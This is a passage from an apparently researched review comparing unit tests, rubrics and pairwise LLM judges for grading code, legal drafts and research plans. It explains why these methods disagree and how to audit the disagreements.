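| Tests by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to the other 15 patches | 33.2% | 47.6% |
| Random choice | 22.6% | 39.6% |

On Qwen3-32B's patches, the rubrics lead the direct score by about 18 problems out of 500. That lead would be statistically significant only if the two methods had different results on fewer than about 80 problems, and the paper doesn't report how many differed. The rubrics have a similar lead on the other model's patches, which makes it less likely that the difference is due to chance.

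It's less clear that the rubrics' lead over the direct score comes from using criteria. GPT-5 produced the direct score from the problem and the patch, without access to the project. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote its rubrics without access to the project, the result on Qwen3-32B's patches fell by 4.0 points to 36.6%, slightly below the direct score. On Qwen3-Coder's patches, it fell by only 1.4 points to 52.8%, still above the direct score. Knowledge of the project therefore explains all of the lead for Qwen3-32B and about a third of it for Qwen3-Coder. A fairer test would give the direct judge the same access.

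The choice of model mattered more for writing the rubrics than for applying them. Choosing among Qwen3-Coder's patches with rubrics written by Qwen3-32B solved about 43% of problems, not far above choosing at random. With rubrics written by the three strongest models, the figure was about 54%. Using the cheaper GPT-5-mini instead of GPT-5 as the grader lowered the result only from 54.2% to 52.6%, which is within the margin of error.

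Generated tests did hardly better than choosing the patch most like the other 15, which is surprising because they are the only method here that runs the code. A generated test file has to run in the project's environment, and the study gave a score of zero if the model failed to produce one. The tests also have to accept correct patches, which is difficult to ensure.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tested models of 3 to 72 billion parameters as both judges and test writers on HumanEval problems. As judges, the models identified correct solutions fairly well, with F1 scores of 0.74 to 0.90. The tests they wrote caught at least 94% of wrong solutions but accepted only 19% to 42% of correct ones. One wrong expected value in a set of tests is enough to fail every correct solution. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is much stronger than these models, so its tests were probably better, but wrong expected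 values could still partly explain why its tests performed poorly.

Given the poor results from model-written tests, a team without good tests shouldn't assume that such tests are a more reliable reference than a rubric just because they run the code. These results aren't evidence against the hidden tests, which developers wrote and checked against a working fix.

### When the tests pass and the rubric objects

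Some patches passed the hidden tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric. Either method could be wrong in these cases, because the hidden tests also have gaps. In one case, saving a figure in the plotting library Matplotlib crashed if the figure contained a smaller inset plot. Qwen3-32B's patch stopped the crash by treating the inset as having no size. The patch passed the tests, but the saved figure could now show the inset in the wrong place. The rubric was right in this case, because it required the inset to keep its position and size.

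Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5 review such objections on a sample of 100 problems, and it classified 54% as useful. The most common useful objections were that the patch missed the cause of the bug or failed to handle an edge case. The other 46% included objections based on criteria that repeated another criterion or demanded one particular solution. The Matplotlib rubric, for example, requires the fix to set a certain variable in a certain function, so a patch that solved the problem another way would lose those points.

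The 54% is weak evidence. GPT-5 was reviewing its own verdicts on the patches, although this time its prompt included the reference fix and the hidden tests. No human checked its labels. "Useful" also covers objections to unrelated edits or slow code, which can be fair even if a patch works, so the 54% isn't an estimate of how many passing patches are wrong.

The developers' own fixes provide a way to check the rubrics without relying on GPT-5's opinion of its verdicts. These fixes all pass the hidden tests, and the projects accepted them, but they scored only 0.82 on average with Claude Sonnet 4.5's rubrics, mainly because they edited different places from those the rubrics specified. So some of the rubrics' strictness towards passing patches is a flaw in the rubrics themselves.

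### Has anyone compared all three methods?

No published study appears to report kappa between a pairwise judge, a rubric and unit tests on the same prompts. Several studies contain part of the comparison:

| Study | Tests | Rubric | Pairwise judge | Other LLM grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raghavendra and colleagues | yes | yes | no | direct score for each patch |
| Amin and colleagues | yes | two criteria | no | probability of acceptance |
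| Jiang and colleagues | yes | no | yes | score from 1 to 5 |
| Yan and colleagues | yes | no | no | three categories |

*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) uses rubric criteria to explain why developers and LLM judges prefer different programs. It measures the judges against developers' preferences, not unit tests.

Results from separate studies can't show how often an LLM judge and a rubric agree on the same code. As a pairwise judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the passing program in 82% of pairs. The ROC-AUC from Raghavendra and colleagues implies that a rubric gives the passing program the higher score in 88.6% of pairs. If both figures held for the same pairs, the judge and the rubric could agree on anywhere from 71% to 93% of them, depending on how many errors they shared. Kappa could range from 0.41 to 0.87.

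The patches from Raghavendra and colleagues already have test results and rubric scores, so running a pairwise judge on a sample of them would complete the comparison, though the result would depend heavily on how ties are treated. On 48.6% of the problems, none of Qwen3-32B's 16 patches passed, and on the rest fewer than half passed on average. In a randomly chosen pair of patches from the same problem, one would therefore pass and the other fail at most about 27% of the time, and the remaining pairs would be ties.

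## Do rubric scores and pairwise preferences agree on the same tasks?

Rubric scores and pairwise preferences often agree on which models are better overall, but much less is known about how often they agree on single outputs. In the most direct comparison so far, lawyers' preferences usually favoured the output that researchers had designed to be better, while their rubric scores favoured it only slightly more often than chance. Output length may explain much of that difference, so the result doesn't prove that preferences measure quality better.

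### Thirty legal tasks

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 tasks from a private benchmark by Harvey, a legal AI company, with 16 on business deals and 14 on litigation. Typical tasks are drafting a closing checklist for a share purchase and preparing questions for a first client interview. Each task has a rubric, written by legal experts, that awards points for required content and deducts points for faults such as invented facts or irrelevant material.

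Yang and colleagues instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" outputs on six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance. They used the order of these levels as the reference label because a rubric and a preference each define quality, so neither can be the standard for judging the other.

Fifty-one lawyers with a median of ten years' experience graded the outputs. For each task, a lawyer received one output from each of the three levels and either scored them all with the rubric or compared them in pairs. The method alternated from task to task, so no lawyer used both on the same task. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences.

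| | Preferences | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs in which the higher level wins | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per evaluation | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

Tied rubric scores count as half a win. The difference of 12.7 percentage points in the first row has a 95% interval of 6.7 to 18.6.

These figures compare each method with the intended order, not with the other method. If their errors were independent, preferences and rubric scores would favour the same output in only about 51% of pairs (0.669 × 0.542 + 0.331 × 0.458), for a kappa of about 0.03. Agreement could be as high as 87% if their errors overlapped as much as possible.

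### Why the gap in rank correlation is so large

The rank correlation pools the judgments of about 17 lawyers per task and method into a single order of the three levels. Pooling turns a modest individual advantage into a large collective one. If 17 lawyers each pick the higher level 66.9% of the time, independently of one another, their majority is right 93% of the time. At 54.2%, the majority is right only 64% of the time. (The study pools rubric scores by averaging them, not by majority vote, but the effect is similar.)

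The correlation is also coarse because there are only three levels. Without ties, it can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1 on a given task, so swapping two neighbouring levels in a correct ranking lowers it from 1 to 0.5. A random order averages 0, not far below the rubrics' 0.150.

With more lawyers, the correlation for preferences would approach 1 even if each lawyer were only modestly accurate. Rubric averages would converge on the order the criteria reward, which may be different. The 66.9% and 54.2% figures are the relevant ones for anyone relying on a single verdict. When two lawyers compared the same pair of levels, they favoured the same one only 55.3% of the time, though they generally saw different versions of the outputs.

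### Is the intended order a fair standard?

Asking a model for "excellent" work doesn't guarantee better work. Yang and colleagues had several ways of varying quality reviewed by a lawyer with over 30 years of experience, who considered the prompted differences realistic. GPT-5.4 also preferred the excellent output to the good one in 69 of 100 pairs, and the good one to the intermediate one in 67 of 100. But GPT-5.4 made these judgments by pairwise comparison, so they can't show that the quality order is neutral between rubric scoring and pairwise comparison.

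Yang and colleagues considered using work by lawyers of different seniority instead. Someone would have had to rank that work by quality, which raises the same measurement problem. Benchmarks also mostly grade model outputs.

Real work is also more uneven than these outputs. For example, it can be strong in analysis but imprecise. In a follow-up using outputs with mixed levels of the six qualities, GPT-5.4 favoured the output with the higher average level in 58% of pairs when it chose between them directly and in 45% when it scored them with a rubric. The gap between the two methods was similar to the one for neighbouring levels in the main study, but no lawyers graded the follow-up outputs.

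The results by seniority give another reason for doubt. Lawyers with 4 to 7 years of experience preferred the higher level in 74.3% of pairs, compared with only 55.7% for those with 20 years or more. The senior group had just seven people, so the difference could be chance, or very experienced lawyers may not have found the "excellent" outputs much better.

### How much of the advantage is length?

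The higher-level output was longer in 99.3% of the pairs, and excellent outputs were typically twice as long as intermediate ones. Length could have influenced the lawyers, but they didn't match the intended order often enough to have simply chosen the longer text each time.

To test this, 12 of the lawyers returned to judge 300 pairs again. The excellent output stayed the same, but Claude rewrote the lower-level one so that it was now longer by about as much as it had been shorter. The excellent output's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. Yang and colleagues split the original advantage into a part that depends on length, L, and a remainder, Q:

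**before = 0.5 + Q + L** and **after = 0.5 + Q − L**

This gives L = (0.703 − 0.437)/2 = 0.133 and Q = 0.070. Length therefore accounts for 13.3 of the original 20.3 points above chance, or about 66%. The interval for Q runs from 0.7 to 13.2 points, so the part unrelated to length could be very small.

Yang and colleagues warn against treating the whole 66% as bias, because edge cases and careful reasoning take space. That is fair, and the longer rewrites may also have contained more useful analysis. The experiment still weakens the main result considerably. With length balanced, the model implies a win rate of 57.0% for preferences, not far above the 54.2% for rubrics. The figures come from different samples, and the rubric figure isn't corrected for length, so comparing them can't show which method is better.

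### Did the rubrics get a fair test?

Most of the criteria didn't separate excellent outputs from intermediate ones. When Yang and colleagues compared the two on criteria that award points, the outputs received equal points in 75.4% of comparisons. The excellent output received more points in 14.1% and fewer in 10.5%. The lawyers' total scores were widely spread, so the ties weren't caused by every output scoring near the maximum.

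The rubrics may have measured something else. Harvey explained the purpose of 84 items from five of the rubrics, and 67 of them (80%) matched one of the six qualities that the prompts had varied, but most of those 67 concerned completeness. A rubric that checks whether a memo covers the required points should give equal marks to two memos that both cover them, even if one argues much better. Some rubrics also had only two or three criteria.

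Yang and colleagues accept that different rubrics might have done better. The study is good evidence that these expert-written rubrics missed the differences created by the prompts, but weaker evidence about rubrics written to detect those differences.

### LLM graders and point deductions

Yang and colleagues also had eight LLMs grade the legal outputs by both methods. All eight matched the intended order more often with pairwise preferences than with rubric scores. The table shows five of them.

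| Grader | Preferences | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.0% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 44.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |

A program that always chose the longer output would score 99.3% on this test, so the result does not show that Claude Opus 4.8 is a better judge of legal work than the lawyers.

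Several graders' rubric scores favoured the lower level more often than the higher one. For GPT-5.4, point deductions explain much of this:

| GPT-5.4's average points | Intermediate | Good | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awarded | 9.4 | 9.9 | 10.3 |
| Deducted | 1.9 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Net score | 7.5 | 7.6 | 7.3 |

The better outputs earned more points but also lost more to deductions. Without deductions, the share of tasks on which excellent outputs averaged higher than intermediate ones rose from 37% to 83%. For the lawyers' scores, it rose only from 57% to 63%.

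GPT-5.4 may have penalised long outputs too readily. But longer outputs can contain more invented facts and irrelevant material. If these ones did, the deductions were justified and the intended order was partly wrong. Someone would have to check a sample of the deductions by hand to find out.

### Research plans

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans and had experts compare its plans with those of the original model on 100 machine learning problems. Three experts judged each pair and marked which rubric items each plan met. Both methods favoured the trained model. The experts preferred its plans 70% of the time and judged that they met 79.8% of rubric items, compared with 73.8% for the original model's plans.

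Three LLM graders did the same two jobs, and the table compares their judgments with those of the expert majority. Each range covers the results for the two models' plans.

| LLM grader | Kappa on preferences | Kappa on rubric items | Agrees when experts say "met" | Agrees when experts say "not met" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 22–29% | 95–98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.27 | 0.17–0.25 | 46–49% | 89–91% |
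| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.08 | 0.13–0.16 | 31–34% | 96–98% |

Of the three graders, GPT-5 agreed most with the experts' preferences but least with their rubric verdicts. A grader that performs well with one method therefore needs a separate check before a team uses it with the other. On preferences, a majority vote of the three graders had a kappa of 0.30, lower than GPT-5's 0.44 on its own, though GPT-5's figure is uncertain, with a margin of 0.20.

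The LLM graders were far stricter than the experts on rubric items, probably largely because the standards differed. The automated grading counted an item as met only if the relevant part of the plan broke none of seven general guidelines, such as giving specific details and justifying each choice. The experts tended to accept an item if the plan addressed it, even imperfectly.

The two methods could also give different results on whether training had helped. When Goel and colleagues trained a model on recent preprints, its average rubric score from the three LLM graders rose in all eight subjects tested. Yet Claude Sonnet 4, one of those graders, preferred the trained model's plans in only 29.3% of direct comparisons, while GPT-5 preferred them in 55.9% and Gemini in 64.8%. Without Claude's own rubric scores for these plans, we can't tell whether its scores and preferences conflicted or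 whether it rated the plans less favorably than the other graders did under both methods.

### Ranking models

*Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 15 models could form useful hypotheses from incomplete evidence, such as the records of a server failure. An LLM grader compared the outputs in pairs on six qualities and also scored them from 1 to 5 on each quality. The model rankings from the two methods had a Kendall correlation of 0.52 to 0.82, depending on the field. Ignoring ties, the methods therefore put 76% to 91% of model pairs in the same order.

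Rubric scores bunched near the top. In the scientific fields, 95% to 98% were 4 or higher, which leaves little room to separate good models. Zhong and colleagues report that the pairwise ratings were spread 430 to 725 times more widely than the rubric scores, but that ratio means little because the unit of the pairwise ratings is arbitrary. Experts' rankings closely matched the pairwise ranking (correlation 0.90). However, the experts also compared pairs, so this doesn't show that the rubric ranking was worse.

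LLM graders also seem to agree with one another more about preferences than about scores. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) estimated how reliably a single judge could separate models given unlimited prompts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the estimate was 0.986 for pairwise comparisons in both orders, and between 0.600 and 0.792 for scores from 0 to 5.

Anand concludes that the problem lies in scoring rather than in LLM judges themselves. But the contrast between scores and pairwise preferences is weaker with good judges. The lower estimates for scores come from a panel that included a deliberately weak judge and an outdated one. With only the six current judges, those estimates rose to between 0.798 and 0.929. The pairwise experiment covered only 11 systems, and its interval for newer systems (0.824 to 0.983) overlaps that range.

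### Judges that style can distract

The small differences that a direct comparison reveals aren't always relevant. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took pairs of MT-Bench answers and told a model to make the losing answer sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing its facts. Four open models then judged each pair again. The rewrite reversed the preference in about 35% of direct comparisons, but it changed the order in only 9% of cases when the judges scored each answer separately from 1 to 7.

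Stable verdicts can still be wrong, so a second experiment tested accuracy using instructions that a program can check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. When the worse answer broke one or two instructions but sounded assertive, pairwise judges became much less accurate, while judges that scored each answer separately still identified the better one about as often as before.

The pairwise judges also rarely chose a tie, even though the prompt allowed it. When both answers followed every instruction, the judges chose a tie at most 7.3% of the time, whereas separate scores for the two answers were equal at least 84.6% of the time.

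Tripathi and colleagues conclude that separate scores are more reliable for tasks with clear requirements. Their evidence supports this for the judges they tested, but those judges are now old, and two have only 3 billion parameters. The study used one overall score, not a rubric with several criteria. The rewriting may also have made some of the weaker MT-Bench answers clearer, so a changed preference may not always have been a mistake.

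### The case for comparison

The best argument for preferences is Thurstone's observation that people find it easier to say which of two things is better than to score one. The lawyers' results fit this, since comparing took them less than half as long per evaluation as scoring. The same pattern appears with paintings. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), art experts agreed with one another more when they compared pairs than when they scored single works, in at least 14 of 15 combinations of painting type and quality.

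Preferences can also reflect qualities that the rubric leaves out. A lawyer may recognise a persuasive brief without being able to list in advance what makes it so. This explanation is plausible, but the legal study gives it little support. The most senior lawyers gained least from comparing, whereas they should have gained most if expertise they couldn't put into words were the main reason for the advantage.

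The gain from pairwise comparison can also be modest. *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026) tested how well LLM judges reproduced people's ratings of 4,897 records. On one set of ratings, GPT-5.4 ordered 70.1% of pairs correctly when it compared the records directly and 68.3% when it scored each one from 1 to 7.

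### The case for criteria

A rubric shows what went wrong. *JoyFrontBench* (Qiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a personal finance application that earned 90% of the available task score but failed as a whole because it missed a mandatory criterion. When a user entered a transfer of −5 dollars, the application dropped the minus sign and offered to send 5 dollars. The failed criterion identifies that fault, so a developer knows what to fix and a reviewer can repeat the check. A preference for another application would not by itself reveal the problem.

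People can also find and correct some of a rubric's errors. The legal study could trace GPT-5.4's reversed ranking to deductions only because the rubric recorded points separately. By contrast, Yang and colleagues needed new outputs and 300 more judgments to estimate how much length influenced preferences.

But rubrics don't remove the incentive to write more. Goel and colleagues noticed in early experiments that training on rubric scores made plans much longer, because a longer plan has more chances to satisfy a rubric item. They had to limit plans to 750 words.

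Qiao and colleagues use each method where it seems to fit best. An LLM grader checks an application's behaviour against pass/fail criteria and compares its appearance with that of a reference version. The grader agreed with human verdicts on 83.5% of 726 criteria (kappa 0.65) and on 86.7% of 15 appearance comparisons. With so few comparisons, the true rate of agreement on appearance could be anywhere from about 60% to 98%. These figures can't show which method is more reliable, because the criteria and the comparisons cover different qualities.

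## How can one find out why two methods disagree?

Kappa measures how much two methods disagree, but not why. There is a separate check for each possible cause: an erratic or biased grader, a wrong reference, a prompt that allows two readings, or methods that measure different things.

| Cause | Check | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation | Run the grader several times on the same items | Its verdict changes from run to run |
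| Systematic bias | Compare the two kinds of disagreement in the 2×2 table | Most errors go the same way |
| Faulty reference | Inspect the tests or labels | A test misses a bug or demands something the prompt doesn't |
| Ambiguous prompt or criterion | Have several people grade the items separately | People disagree too |
| Real difference in what is measured | Have an expert review the disputed items | Each verdict is right about a different quality |

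### Random variation and direction

Running each method again on the same outputs is the easiest check, and it often rules out random variation as the main cause. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, the judges were reasonably consistent with themselves but disagreed substantially with one another.

Rerunning only the disputed items overstates how much of the disagreement is due to chance. Some of them will switch to agreement, but the rerun leaves out the agreed items that would have switched to disagreement. It should therefore include a sample of agreed items.

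A small sample can also make two methods favour different models. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, estimates that detecting a preference with 90% probability takes about 2.63/δ² judgments, where δ is the distance of the win rate from 50%. For a win rate of 55%, that is about 1,050 judgments. Of the code comparisons Lee analysed, 41% had win rates within 10 points of 50%.

Bias usually causes many more disagreements in one direction than in the other. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) compared an LLM grader's labels with a person's on 521 fields of bibliographic references. The LLM chose the harsher of two labels and the person the milder one 44 times, while the reverse happened once. One reason was that the person accepted a preprint and its published version as the same work, while the LLM treated their different identifiers as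 an error.

If most disagreements between an LLM judge and a person go in one direction, either grader could be biased, since the person could be too lenient. The judge can also have a position bias when the disagreements split evenly, because that bias cancels out if the order of the outputs is random.

### Faulty references and ambiguous criteria

If unit tests are the reference, someone has to compare them with the prompt to find checks that are too weak or too strict. Human labels need checking too. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) sorted the cases in which people and an automated grader disagreed about an answer, and attributed 19.0% of them to human reading errors.

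Several people have to grade the same items independently to find out which are ambiguous. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, classified texts from 14 political science studies themselves and had 13 LLMs do the same with identical instructions. They compared the LLMs with one person at a time and called a text ambiguous if the other two disagreed about it. In the seven studies with the highest human agreement, the LLMs matched the person on 89% of clear texts and 66% of ambiguous ones.

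The three then rewrote one vague set of instructions. Their agreement with one another (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, so the wording had probably caused much of the disagreement. They may have understood the new instructions unusually well because they wrote them, but most of the recent LLMs also agreed more closely with the three after the rewrite.

Low agreement between people doesn't by itself rule out the grader as a source of error. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.395 between two people and 0.405 to 0.469 between people and its judge, and attributes most of the error to ambiguous labels. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison covers only 30 items, so each kappa has a margin of error of roughly 0.3.

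### Expert review

Experts should grade a disputed output before they see either verdict, then decide whether each verdict is right about the quality it measures. Both verdicts can be right, as when the tests and a judge of clarity disagree about the median function. In that case, correcting errors won't remove the disagreement.

Reviewing only the disputed items inflates agreement. For *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), which tests whether models invent code libraries and functions, researchers labelled 138 responses without seeing the LLM judge's labels. They then re-examined and settled every disagreement, and the final kappa was 0.91. This procedure can correct human errors that caused disagreements, but not mistakes the human and the judge share, so 0.91 is probably too high.

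### An invented audit of 40 disagreements

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose unit tests and an LLM rubric grader each pass or fail 200 Python functions, and the grader passes any function it scores at 0.5 or higher.

| | Tests: pass | Tests: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: pass | 90 | 28 | 118 |
| Grader: fail | 12 | 70 | 82 |
| Total | 102 | 98 | 200 |

Observed agreement is 0.80, chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.60. In 28 of the 40 disagreements, only the grader passes the function. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 2% of the time.

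The team runs the grader five more times on each disputed function and takes the majority verdict. Six disagreements disappear. It does the same for 40 of the 160 functions on which the methods agreed, and one becomes a disagreement, which suggests that about four of the 160 would. Using majority verdicts for every function would therefore leave about 38 disagreements, not 34.

Someone then reads the tests for the other 34 functions. Five correct functions failed because a test required a type of error that wasn't specified in the prompt, and two functions passed despite bugs that the tests didn't detect. Three programmers separately decide whether each of the remaining 27 meets the prompt's requirements. They disagree on six, mostly because the prompt doesn't specify how to treat missing values.

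An expert reviews the last 21. In ten cases, both methods were right about what they measure. Six of these functions have a bug that the grader noticed, but good documentation lifted their scores above 0.5, as it did for output B. The other four work but have no documentation. In the remaining 11 cases the grader was wrong, and in ten of those it overlooked a bug.

| Cause | Only the grader passes | Only the tests pass | Total |
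|---|---|---|---|
| Random variation | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Faulty tests | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Ambiguous prompt | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Real difference | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Grader error, mostly lenient | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| **Total** | **28** | **12** | **40** |

The first table suggested a lenient grader, but leniency explains only 10 of the 28 functions that the grader alone passed.

### A real audit

*Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) breaks down a much worse disagreement. Claude Sonnet 5 and native speakers of 11 languages examined wrong answers to maths problems and decided whether the model that wrote them had noticed a key detail and then dropped or misused it. Of 142 items, both said yes to 38 and both said no to 34. Claude alone said yes to 56, and the speakers alone to 14. Kappa was 0.093, compared with 0.932 when the same graders judged whether the final answer was correct.

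The criterion might have been too vague for anyone to apply, so a second speaker of each language graded the same items. On the 121 items where both human graders gave a definite answer, their kappa with each other was 0.659, while neither group's kappa with Claude exceeded 0.094. Beesetty then gave Claude the human graders' exact instructions, and on 106 items its kappa with the second group rose from 0.147 to 0.636.

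The original prompt had a broader definition, a different example and a different answer format, so the prompt seems to have caused most of the disagreement. However, the 106 items exclude the ones Claude called unclear this time, and the shared example may have led Claude and the people to the same narrow reading.

The 56 to 14 split led Beesetty to another fault, in two problems that asked what share of some puppies had spots. The Bengali and Chinese translations left out the phrase saying that 702 of the puppies had spots, so the text supported an answer of 11% while the reference answer was 89%. Claude often marked models down for leaving out a detail that their version of the problem didn't contain.

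Across all problems, Claude said yes 1.81 times as often as the people did, but only 1.17 times as often with those two problems excluded. Kappa was still only 0.18 without them, so the two problems explain most of the imbalance but little of the low agreement.

Graders may also disagree because they saw different text. The human graders and Claude disagreed in only four cases about whether the final answer was correct, and Beesetty traced all four to truncated text. In two of them, the human grader's copy stopped before the answer.

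Assigning a single cause to each disagreement can also be misleading. Beesetty's original classifier checked for several kinds of reasoning failure in a fixed order and kept the first match, but 50.1% of the wrong answers showed evidence of more than one kind. The share assigned to the dropped-detail category ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%, depending on the order of the checks. An audit should therefore allow several causes per item or state the order of its checks.

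### Do judges beat people on contested items?

Earlier research found that LLM judges can seem to outperform people on the items that people dispute most. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) shows how an unfair comparison can produce this result.

Studies often pool several people's ratings into one label, such as the median, which reduces the effect of individual mistakes. They then compare the judge with the pooled label, but compare people with one another. Suppose the judge and every person independently give the right yes/no verdict 70% of the time. Two people then agree on 58% of items, while the judge agrees with the majority of five people on 63%, although it is no more accurate than any of them.

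He and colleagues' baseline holds out each person in turn and measures how closely that person's ratings match the median of the others. They applied it to three benchmarks:

- 1,163 summaries of code, with three raters each
- 400 commit messages (short notes describing a change to code), with six raters each
- 124 pieces of Java code rated for readability by nine people

The table gives Krippendorff's alpha. "Original judge" is the best judge from each earlier study: GPT-4-turbo for summaries, GPT-4 for commit messages and Mistral Large for readability.

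| Quality rated | Between people | Held-out person | Original judge | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary content, Java | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Summary content, Python | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Commit message: what changed | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Commit message: why | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
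| Readability | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

In the last two rows, the original judge beats the agreement between people but not the held-out person. (The 0.12 gap on readability could be chance.)

Comparing the judge with the held-out person also removes most of its lead on contested commit messages. When people differed by at least two points on how well a message explained the reason for a change, GPT-4 scored 0.63, compared with 0.40 between people and 0.57 for the held-out person. But on the most contested code summaries, GPT-4-turbo scored 0.45 for Java and 0.41 for Python, while the held-out person scored about zero.

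The way researchers select contested items could explain that lead. They count an item as contested when its human raters disagree, so agreement among those raters is bound to be low. The judge's rating plays no part in the selection.

To measure this effect, He and colleagues put a human rater in the judge's place and used disagreement between the other two raters to identify contested summaries. This rater exceeded the human baseline by 0.48 on Java and 0.39 on Python, while GPT-4-turbo exceeded it by only 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries. GPT-4-turbo's apparent advantage is therefore not evidence that it judges disputed summaries better than people do.

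The newer models didn't consistently improve on the original judges. Each agreed more closely with the pooled human label in at most four of nine comparisons, which include two further qualities of code summaries. This doesn't prove that they judge worse, because they used prompts written for older models and were compared only with human opinion. A judge that noticed an omission all three raters had missed would score lower for it.

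### What does each grader reward?

*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* presents TRACE, a method for estimating which qualities developers and LLM judges reward. It uses about 500 pairs of outputs each from code completion, chat and edits to existing code. An LLM lists ways the paired outputs differ, and people add their own criteria. An LLM then scores each pair on every criterion, giving −1 if the first output meets it better, 1 if the second does and 0 if they are equal.

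A logistic regression finds the weights β that best predict the developers' choices from these scores, s:

**P(second output wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₁s₁ + β₂s₂ + …))**

A separate regression for each judge estimates how much weight that judge gives each criterion. Suppose the weight on "explains the code at length" is −0.3 for developers and 0.4 for a judge. If two outputs differ only on that criterion, developers choose the longer explanation 43% of the time and the judge chooses it 60% of the time.

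Across 13 judges, eight criteria had significantly different weights. In chat, judges preferred longer explanations of code and developers preferred shorter ones. In code completion, judges gave more weight than developers to whether the code fitted its function, and less to clarity. In one pair, the developer chose the completion that wrote out the starting case, while five of the eight judges with stable verdicts chose the more compact one.

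A lower weight may reflect random choices rather than a different preference. If a judge often chooses at random, all its weights shrink towards zero, so it will seem to undervalue clarity along with everything else. Several of these judges often changed their verdicts when the outputs were reordered, so noise may explain part of the result. Opposite preferences, as with long explanations, are stronger evidence of a real difference.

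Even then, the weights are correlations. If long explanations tend to come with another feature that isn't on the list, the weight for length will include that feature's effect. Changing only the length of an explanation and asking both the developers and the judges again would test the effect of length directly.

### When a judge rejects an equivalent solution

A judge can also apply a criterion too literally. In Li, Zheng and colleagues' *WebDevJudge* (2025), a benchmark of 654 pairs of web pages, one criterion required a row for rating a "Demonstration". The page had such a row, labelled "Presentation". A person accepted it, but an LLM and an agent that operated the page both rejected it. The criterion would have been ambiguous on its own, but the instructions said that an equivalent feature with different wording should count, so the LLM and the agent were wrong.

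Li and colleagues also built 502 smaller checks of whether a page could perform a given task. GPT-4.1 read the code, while an agent, UI-TARS-1.5, tried the page. Both were right 75.1% of the time, but the published precision and recall imply very different errors:

| Error | GPT-4.1 | UI-TARS-1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a feature that doesn't work | 97 | 42 |
| Rejects a feature that works | 28 | 83 |

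GPT-4.1 could find relevant code but couldn't check what happened when the code ran. The agent could check this, but when it failed to operate a page, it sometimes reported that the feature didn't work.

The human experts also disagreed, but mostly about whether the difference between two pages was large enough to name a winner, rather than about which page was better. Without a rubric, two experts gave the same verdict on 65% of 100 pairs, and agreement rose to 91.3% when ties were excluded.

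### Can another model settle the disagreement?

If experts are scarce, another model can adjudicate. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, used one to investigate why coding agents' own checks had missed the errors in 249 incorrect programs. The agents had submitted these programs for finite element analysis, a way of calculating how structures bend and move.

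GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 independently labelled each case using six categories of faulty checking, more than one of which could apply. They chose exactly the same labels for 104 programs. The other 145 went to GPT-6 Astra, which received the original material and the three judges' labels and reasons, with the judges' names hidden. Its instructions were to reassess the evidence and not to follow the majority. It could also add labels that no judge had chosen.

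The 42% rate of full agreement looks low because the three judges had to match on all six categories. Fleiss' kappa for single categories ranged from 0.55 to 0.88. Given how common each category was, those kappas imply that all three judges agreed on 75% to 98% of programs, depending on the category. Multiplying the six shares gives 43%, close to the observed 42%.

All six categories were more common in the final labels than in the judges' original verdicts. For example, the judges chose the category for checks that repeat the program's own mistake in 23.4% of their verdicts, but it applied to 28.5% of programs after adjudication. GPT-6 Astra may have found faults that the judges missed, or it may find faults too readily, as Claude did with Beesetty's original prompt.

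Telling these explanations apart would require human labels, and Hamdi and colleagues acknowledge that some programs may still have the wrong labels. The procedure accepted the 104 unanimous cases without further review, although three judges can make the same mistake. An expert should check a sample of the unanimous cases as well as the adjudicated ones.

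## What reduces disagreement, and does it make the grades more accurate?

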